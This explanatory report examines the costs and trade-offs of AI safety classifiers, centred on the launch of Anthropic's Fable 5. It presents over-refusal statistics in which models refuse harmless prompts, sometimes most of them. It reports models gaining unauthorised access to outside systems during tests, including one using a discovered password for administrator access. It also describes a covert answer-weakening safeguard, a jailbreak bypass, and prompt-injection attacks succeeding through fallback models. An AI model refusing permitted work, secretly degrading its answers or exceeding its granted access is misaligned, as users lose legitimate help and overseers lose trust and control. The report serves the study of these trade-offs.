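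The 0.05% refusal rate also comes from a month-long shadow run, in which the classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic could therefore measure how often the system would have refused, but not how users would have reacted. At that rate, someone who sends 100 queries a week would get two or three refusals a year, if refusals were spread evenly.

The computing needed to run a classifier fell by a factor of more than 20 in about a year. A manager who still relied on the 2025 figure would greatly overestimate how much computing a new classifier needs, and one who remembered the prototype that refused 44% of traffic would overestimate refusals by even more.

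### How researchers measure over-refusal

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. Researchers must decide what counts as a refusal and which prompts count as harmless, and their choices can change the rate a lot.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts refusals with software that looks for a close match between the opening of each answer and a list of stock refusals. On 913 harmless prompts from the OR-Bench-Hard test, an ordinary Mistral model refused 1.33% and a version modified for safety refused 1.86%, a difference of about five prompts. The method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it counts an answer that apologizes and then helps as a refusal, and it can miss a refusal that politely changes the subject.

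Weidener and colleagues, who had run into refusals in their own work, wrote 47 sets of three prompts about designing or studying proteins. Each set kept the task the same but varied the protein, which came from a human, a dangerous pathogen, or a source under strict controls, such as a toxin. They called the last group dual-use because such work can serve both medicine and weapons. Each of 19 models answered every prompt five times, and three AI judges sorted the answers into five categories, from full help to no useful response.

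To judge whether a model refuses the right things, they used a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses everything or nothing.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
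| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. Weidener and colleagues concluded that Anthropic had burdened researchers without making the model safer. The burden is clear, but the test could not have detected a safety gain, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt in it. Opus 4.7 may have blocked more of the dangerous requests that the test didn't include.

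A model's J also rises with some refusals that may be mistakes. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which a scientist might want for a treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets a low J because it refused few such prompts, yet it refused 96% of attempts on 15 separate prompts that explicitly asked for something harmful. It may have been distinguishing between research and misuse more sensibly than its low J suggests.

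Small changes to a test can also affect how often a model refuses. When Weidener and colleagues varied the general instructions given to five models, the refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A lab that tests a model under one set of instructions may therefore measure a very different refusal rate from the one an operator sees under another.

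False refusals have become less common in some newer models and more common in others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models told to answer as people from particular social groups. False refusals fell between earlier and later versions of Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma 2, whose 9-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 13.2% of prompts about offensive language. In cybersecurity tests in its coding product, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

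A lab's published figures can also leave out the refusals that customers notice most. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But most customers get Fable 5.1, whose stricter classifiers block some harmless work in biology and cybersecurity. A reader could wrongly assume that the Mythos 5.1 result also applies to Fable 5.1.

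The meaning of "false positive" also varies. In that system card, Anthropic defined false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block", which seems to leave out harmless requests blocked on purpose as part of the safety margin. In its August post on biology safeguards, Anthropic counted requests inside the margin as false positives. A lab could report fewer false positives by using the narrower definition while blocking just as many harmless requests.

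### What a release committee can see

Anyone deciding whether to keep, weaken or strengthen a classifier will have much better evidence about some of its effects than others.

| Effect of the classifier | Evidence the lab can collect | What the evidence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | Measured usage and bills | Very little |
| Slower answers | Response times | Users who give up because of the wait |
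| Harmless requests blocked | Flag counts, complaints, user ratings | People who leave without complaining |
| Automated jobs that fail | Error logs, reports from large customers | Operators who never adopt the model |
| Harm prevented | Test attacks blocked, suspicious accounts | Incidents that would otherwise have happened |

The evidence can be uneven. Sharma and colleagues measured the classifiers' computing overhead to a tenth of a percentage point, but they had to use a simplified model to estimate how far the classifiers would hold back someone trying to carry out a dangerous project. The model assumes that the person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. For a ten-step project, the chance of a detailed answer at every step would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But if whatever worked at one step also worked at the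 others, the chance could be close to 60%. The researchers described the model as illustrative, and a committee could not sensibly compare its output with the measured overhead.

Waiting to see what happens after release doesn't help much either. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%, as in the earlier invented example, the chance of an incident-free year is 99% with it and 97% without it. After a year without an incident, the committee will have learned almost nothing about whether the safeguard works, though it may have received thousands of complaints.

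This imbalance, which Repenning and Sterman also described in factories, could lead a committee to undervalue a safeguard. If it hears mainly from angry biologists, it will probably overestimate the cost to users in general. But it could also underestimate the cost, because biologists who switch to another company's model may never complain. A committee that sees only the average will underestimate the cost to biologists, since there are too few of them to affect it much.

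## How do people inside AI companies describe the trade-off?

A release committee has to use judgement where its evidence is incomplete, so it matters what people at AI companies believe safeguards cost. Researchers have interviewed people in related jobs at technology companies, but none seem to have published a study that put this question to staff at the leading AI labs. Outsiders have to rely on anonymous remarks to journalists, essays by executives and employees, and the warnings Anthropic gave investors before it went public in November 2026.

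### Interviews with responsible-AI workers

Before labs wrote safety frameworks, technology companies employed people to look for harms in their AI products, such as unfair treatment of some groups of users. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed people who did this work, focusing on major companies that developed or used AI. The semi-structured interviews covered set topics but let the interviewers follow up on unexpected answers. The researchers mapped which parts of a company's structure helped or hindered the work, what arrangements would make it effective, and how a company could adopt them.

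Interviews like these can show which obstacles exist, but not how common each one is or how long it delays a product. The researchers worked in the industry too, at Accenture, Spotify and the non-profit Partnership on AI. That probably helped them understand the answers, though they may have shared their interviewees' outlook.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers, found a gap between what companies promised and what they did. Companies put the product and its performance metrics first, and ethics workers had little formal authority. They had to rely on personal influence to persuade colleagues, often at high personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

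If such a worker finds a problem shortly before a launch, raising it may delay the company by a week and lose the worker the goodwill of a team that wanted to launch on time. A worker who expects that reaction may say nothing, and the managers will then never get to weigh the week's delay against the harm.

The study is good evidence that some workers have this experience, though product managers might describe the same disputes differently. The findings also may not apply to today's leading labs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, has a formal role in releases that these workers lacked. But its framework covers only the most severe risks, so staff who worry about everyday harms may still depend on persuasion.

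### Staff fears about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew about the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

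Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson also pointed out that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that many employees had doubts, and both accepted that safety can take time or money. But their statements don't show how much either company would give up. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new advanced models, which became public six days later, is some evidence against the fear that its executives would always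 put profit first.

Mills's report is strong evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but weak evidence of how widespread they are. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the companies' staff, and some of Mills's sources on the debates worked elsewhere. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who think things are going well.

On the other hand, some worried employees probably keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may censor themselves because they gain when the company releases a model or its market value rises. Confidentiality agreements may also discourage them. The paper offers these as plausible reasons but does not measure how often staff hold back. Outsiders cannot tell whether this silence outweighs the tendency of alarmed employees to speak up.

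The Axios report also reveals more about how staff see the risk than how they see the cost of safeguards. According to Mills, researchers haven't found a technical way to control the most advanced models. An employee who believes this won't argue over whether a classifier blocks too many biology questions. If no available safeguard lowers the risk enough, the company can avoid it only by holding the model back, and the cost of safety becomes everything the company would have earned from the release.

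A few employees have written about the trade-off under their own names. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads the work of making models act as intended, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. This took little courage, because the chief executive had already made a similar case in an essay that the post quoted.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) is by an Anthropic employee who was not writing on the company's behalf. Carlsmith distinguishes three abilities that developers need: making new capabilities safe, judging how risky they are, and holding back when safety requires it. A lab could be good at building safeguards and still be unable to wait for them. The essay shows how one employee reasons about delay, but it isn't evidence of what colleagues believe.

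### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, that includes a list of risks to the business. Anthropic explained in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gave investors notice that the company might not always choose the most profitable option.

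Anthropic also warned that safety measures may slow its capability gains compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, the company said it had already delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month while it strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights.

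Anthropic's public statements about safety can also hurt the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company expected its positions might lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions.

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government then designated the company a national security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. This cost came from the government's reaction to the restriction, so testing the models could not have measured it in advance.

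The reported disclosures don't put a price on the month's delay, and it would be hard to calculate one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives third-quarter revenue of about $17.0 billion, up $5.4 billion from the quarter before. If all of that growth had arrived a month later, the quarter's revenue would have been lower by roughly a third of the increase:

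$5.4 billion ÷ 3 = $1.8 billion

This figure is probably much too high for a single late model, because customers kept buying Anthropic's existing models. The true cost could be close to zero if the company would have spent the month waiting for computing power anyway. It could also exceed $1.8 billion over time if large customers moved to a rival and stayed. Two executives could disagree in good faith about the cost of the same delay by more than a billion dollars.

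Anthropic's other commitments make any delay feel more expensive. By early November it had promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That averages about $45 billion a year, compared with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, although customers can cut their own usage fairly quickly. If Anthropic holds back a model, it therefore still has to pay for many of the computers that would have run it.

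Companies have a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong in their risk factors, so a warning there that safety "may" affect revenue doesn't show that managers expect it to. Anthropic's list ran to about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of the one Meta published before selling shares. The delay to pretraining is better evidence because it is a specific event, and misleading investors about it could bring legal trouble.

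Readers also disagree about how frank the filing was. In the October article, Mills called it unusually candid. Anthropic had admitted that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company, and so played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both could be right, since a company can list terrible risks and still reassure shareholders that it won't spend too much on preventing them.

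Mowshowitz also suggested several reasons why Anthropic did worse than OpenAI and others in the third quarter. One was Fable's data-retention rules, which Anthropic uses partly to deal with misuse. Others were that customers had disliked several Claude Opus models and been impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Someone at Anthropic who already thought the rules were too strict could easily blame them for the whole slowdown, and nobody could tell from the revenue figures alone whether that was right.

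### Safety as a cost and as an advantage

Executives describe safety both as a sacrifice and as a way to win customers, sometimes in the same essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build carefully and succeed commercially, and to make safety something AI companies compete on. A few sentences later, he wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit", which implies that prudence sometimes costs money.

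These statements are compatible, because a strict classifier may drive away some customers while the company's reputation for care attracts others, such as banks that fear a scandal. To find out which effect is larger, a lab would need to know why customers chose it or left. Amodei argues for competing on safety in his essay, but the essay is not evidence that doing so is profitable.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on the competitive disadvantage of safeguards. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, Kaplan told *Time* in 2026 that commitments binding only Anthropic no longer made sense given what its competitors were doing. A lab may be willing to adopt a safeguard if every other lab does too, but see it as too great a disadvantage to adopt alone.

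Executives also choose their words for their audience. A lab has reason to present safety to customers as a selling point, to investors as a possible drag on profits, and to legislators as a burden all labs should share. These statements may all be true, but they are poor evidence of what executives tell one another when a launch date is at stake. Nearly all of them come from Anthropic, so they may not reflect views at other labs.

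Some executives consider the danger very high. Nolan reported that Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity. Anyone who believes that, and who takes harm to everyone into account, should accept a very large commercial cost for a safeguard that clearly lowered the risk. Such people probably disagree less about the cost than about whether a safeguard works and whether rivals would gain from the delay.

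### Do findings from factories and railways carry over?

Research on ordinary workplaces can suggest what to look for at AI labs, though some findings are more likely to apply than others.

| Finding at other workplaces | Likely at AI labs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workers infer priorities from what supervisors do when work is late | Probably | Launch dates force the same choice |
| Prevention earns little credit | Probably, perhaps more so | Prevented misuse is even harder to see than a prevented breakdown |
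| Workers who feel work-safety tension report more unsafe behaviour | Unknown | No comparable survey of lab staff |
| Managers don't hear about conflicts between safety and output | Partly | Some staff speak publicly, but others have reasons to keep quiet |
| Injuries are higher where firms only just meet profit forecasts | Unknown | Labs have no equivalent of an injury rate |

Unsafe work at an AI lab mainly endangers people outside the lab. An engineer who cuts a safety test short therefore has less personal reason to be careful than a railway worker who skips fall protection, and is less likely to learn from a painful mistake.

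The company may also escape most of the cost of an accident. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and possibly for the whole insurance industry, to cover. If a hypothetical company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a quarter of the harm, because the company can lose no more than it is worth.

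Labs also have too few serious accidents to compare rates between them, as Caskey and Ozel did with injuries across workplaces. Labs could study near misses instead. According to the October article by Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to get administrator access. A lab could check whether teams close to a deadline have more incidents like this, but it would have to account for careful teams finding more of them.

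Lab staff may also have different motives from factory workers, since many presumably took their jobs because they worry about AI. In the November essay, Amodei recalled that the lack of easy answers about AI's risks had raised the question of whether to work in the field at all. People like this may be willing to give up more for safety than a production manager would.

But concern about safety can also make a delay seem more harmful. An employee who thinks their lab is more careful than its rivals may believe that falling behind would make the world less safe. A factory worker has no such reason to think that lower output is dangerous. The employee's belief may be correct, but it lets someone oppose a safeguard in the name of safety, and its influence would be hard to distinguish from that of ordinary commercial pressure.

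Labs could learn much more by surveying their own staff anonymously. They could adapt the railway questions and ask, before test results arrive, how much capability or time people expect to lose by adding a safeguard. Few companies have committed to anything similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety rules of 12 AI companies, and eight got 10% or less for risk culture, which covers how far attention to risk is part of everyday work. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly because it commits to interviewing engineering teams about early signs of risk. xAI said it might survey employees, but about future developments in AI. The scores are based only on published rules, which a lab may not follow, and a lab with a low score may still have a healthy culture.

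## What happened when Anthropic shipped safeguards it expected to frustrate users?

Executives rarely discuss safety in relation to a particular product, but Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It said on launch day that the model's safeguards were too strict and would annoy people. Over the next three months, it changed them several times and usually explained why.

In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams. That meant giving up whatever those people would otherwise have built, a loss that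 counts of blocked requests don't include.

### A deliberately strict launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 was sold to the general public, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to approved organisations. Fable 5's classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

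In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal" and acknowledged that some users would find them frustrating. On launch day, it also reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions, so that figure must have come from testing and early customers, not the general public.

The biology safeguards were the broadest. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it no longer thought that was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 had to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did better than specialised models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The company decided to send almost all biology requests to Opus 4.8.

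As a result, Fable 5 refused to answer some ordinary questions, such as what causes hay fever and how asthma medicine works, according to AIChief's *claude fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell*, which retells a report by The Verge. It did answer "what is cancer" and "what is DNA". Understanding AI titled its article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

Anthropic's staff didn't dispute the complaint. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Business Insider it had been necessary to be "overly conservative". In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become less common. Andrej Karpathy, who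 had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". These are public statements, but they make it unlikely that Anthropic had overlooked how the safeguards would affect users.

### Strictness in place of delay

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a more accurate classifier, but it wrote in August that this would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". It had given a similar reason in the launch announcement, writing that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

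A lab can use a strict classifier instead of delaying a launch. Teaching a classifier to tell a vaccine researcher's question from a weapon maker's takes time. Until the classifier can do that reliably, the lab can set it to block anything near the dangerous subject, so that most of its mistakes are blocks on harmless requests. The band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose is called the safety margin, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

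With a wide margin, more jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) should also be minor ones that reach only the margin. Anthropic distinguishes these from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a particular dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them.

Some evidence suggested that the strict settings worked. According to Anthropic, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tests, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing.

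A cruder and more annoying safeguard let Anthropic launch sooner, though managers often think of safeguards as delaying a launch. The company accepted that the safeguard would frustrate biologists and security workers so that it could sell the model to everyone else. It had an obvious commercial reason to make this choice, and its public explanation doesn't show how much that reason mattered.

Fallback made the strict settings less frustrating for users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 solves 60% of a set of harmless tasks, Opus 4.8 solves 40%, and a classifier wrongly flags 5% of the tasks at random. Refusing the flagged tasks would lower the success rate by 3 points, to 57%. Sending them to Opus 4.8 instead would lower it by only 1 point, to 59%.

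When a safeguard blocks a harmless request, the user's loss depends on how much better the stronger model is at that task. Opus 4.8 usually gave accurate answers to the health questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, so those users lost very little. Users with a problem that only Fable 5 could solve lost the entire benefit of paying twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

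Fable 5 had one more safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page system card. When someone asked for help developing frontier AI models, such as designing chips or building the systems used for large training runs, Anthropic would deliberately weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or making small changes to its weights, rather than by sending the request to Opus 4.8.

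Anthropic said it worried that Claude could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Objections began within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several from people who disagreed about much else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that the measure would hinder people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

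Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made the most detailed criticism, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but legitimate. However, Lambert objected to making the model less intelligent without telling users, because they could then no longer trust it. Lambert also argued that if AI research was as dangerous as biology, it should have had an ordinary classifier too, and that this inconsistency made the measure look like a way to protect Anthropic's lead.

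By 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. It also answered Lambert's question in a statement, which *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

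If a notice appears every time the safeguard triggers, a determined user can keep rephrasing a request until the notice disappears. To stop this, the lab has to block a wider range of similar requests, including more harmless ones. A user who gets no notice can't easily tell which attempt succeeded, so the safeguard can be narrower. Anthropic was therefore accepting more false positives so that users could see when the safeguard triggered. Its spokesperson warned Goldman that users might experience false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

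Anthropic seems to have judged the hidden safeguard by how quickly it could ship and how many harmless requests it would affect. By those measures the burden was tiny. But once people knew about the safeguard, any AI researcher who got a poor answer could wonder whether the model had made a mistake or the safeguard had limited the answer. Tests for false positives would not have measured this doubt, which could affect far more people than the 0.03% figure suggests.

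This is a rare case of a lab admitting that it misjudged the downsides of a safeguard. But the admission came after a day of public criticism, and a little over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. Anthropic may have changed its mind about the principle, or simply decided the argument wasn't worth having. Staff may also have raised the objection before launch and been overruled.

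The change addressed some of the criticism. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust. Willison, a software developer and blogger, wanted Anthropic to stop restricting AI research altogether. Howard's objection still applied, because a visible restriction leaves Anthropic's rivals with a weaker model just as a hidden one does.

### The government wanted more blocking

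Users were complaining that the safeguards caught too much, but the US government was worried about what they missed. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

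Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It tested other models, including Opus 4.8 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that many could find the same vulnerabilities and all could reproduce the exploit code. In its view, the researchers had only gotten Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which it blocks as a safety margin. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself while trying to get its product back on sale, so it had a strong interest in the result.

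Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. It did give a figure for the protection. Release committees usually see the opposite, a figure for the burden on users and none for the protection. The classifier also sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 had its own, weaker safeguards and might have declined. But if Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier added little safety.

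Even so, the decision was easy commercially. In June, Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 at all without an agreement with the government, and losing those sales would have cost much more than some extra false positives. The same number of false positives might have been unacceptable in an ordinary update. How costly a safeguard seems to a lab depends partly on what will happen if the lab doesn't adopt it.

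*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argued that if governments intervene in releases, they should follow a predictable process and tell companies what standards to meet. The article disclosed that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. Without a known standard, a lab has to guess how strict a safeguard must be to satisfy officials, and a lab that has just lost its best product for 19 days will probably err on the side of strictness. As a partial remedy, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how hard they are to find.

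*Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reports mixed reactions to the relaunch. Some users thought the model itself had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company took only a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. People also complained that Fable 5 now censored basic biology questions, although that restriction dated from the original launch. Most users had only three days with the model before the suspension, so many may not have noticed the restriction earlier.

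### How Anthropic reduced the cost to users

Anthropic gave frustrated customers an alternative before it fixed Fable 5. In July it released Claude Opus 5, which had fewer cybersecurity fallbacks and none for biology, because the company considered the model less dangerous in that field. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Opus 5 scored 61 on a broad index of abilities and cost an average of $2.03 per task, compared with 60 and $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback.

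Opus 5 also replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5's biology requests. Each false positive was then less of a problem for users because a better model answered the question, even though the classifier was no more accurate.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced the update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, with comments from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

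The cybersecurity safeguards changed next, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that Fable 5.1, a new version of the model, would block 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests. The table shows which model answered each kind of request after each change.

| Request | 9 June | 1 July | 7 August | 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | Mostly Fable | More often the fallback | As in July | Less often the fallback |
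| Finding flaws in source code | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback | Fable |
| Writing exploits | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| Everyday health and school biology | Mostly fallback | Mostly fallback | Mostly Fable | Mostly Fable |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |

Part of the 60% reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic had decided to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, so it stopped blocking some requests that it used to block on purpose. The rest came from a more precise classifier, but Anthropic did not report the two effects separately.

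Anthropic expected users of its coding product, Claude Code, to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards, presumably the stricter ones from July. If so, about 40% of the July interventions would remain, and users would see fewer than at the June launch unless the July classifier had raised interventions to more than about 2.5 times the June level (1 ÷ 0.4).

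The launch of Fable 5.1 also gave outsiders a rare measurement of how much safeguards reduced a model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have the same weights, and Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks where its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. paddo, a blogger who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the 66 tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs and that none was about cybersecurity, which would mean that false positives caused the whole loss.

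The gap is less certain than it looks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points:

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

A gap of 5.1 points is about 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time. Anthropic attributed the gap to "earlier, less precise" safeguards. It could see which tasks they had interrupted, so its explanation is probably right even if the exact size of the gap is not. Its wording also suggests that the safeguards it shipped had a smaller effect.

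Anthropic also responded to complaints about the 30-day data retention it used to detect misuse. It worked with more than 100 customers to develop a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. The system would start rolling out later in the autumn. Until then, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention, even though this meant giving up some protection against misuse.

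### A weakness in fallback

Fallback sends a suspicious request to another model instead of refusing it, but that model may be easier to attack. Anthropic tested this risk for Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on. The tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads.

In one coding test that paddo describes, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those succeeded. In a test with a stronger attacker, the classifier diverted 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the fallback model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. paddo concluded that the safety mechanism was the weakest part of the product.

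These figures don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the diverted requests. The classifier diverts the requests that look most dangerous, so the ones left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist. Another part of the system card has better evidence. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

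A lab that sends flagged requests to a fallback model to please users can therefore lose some protection, particularly when the fallback model is old. Refusing the requests would avoid this but would make every false positive more disruptive for users. The lab could also use a newer model as the fallback, as Anthropic did for biology, as long as that model isn't dangerous in the same field.

### What the early launch gained

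The improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, which fits Anthropic's estimate that waiting for it would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Fable 5 was suspended for 19 of those days, so the early launch gave users about 40 extra days with it. During that time, programmers and analysts had a stronger model than they would have had otherwise, but most people with biology questions got answers from Opus, which they could have used anyway.

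That comparison favours launching early, but it assumes that Anthropic would have finished the classifier on the same day if it had waited. The work might have taken longer without an early launch, because the company planned to use data from real customers to find false positives. But a later launch with fewer false positives might have earned more goodwill. Nobody has published figures on how many customers the safeguards drove away.

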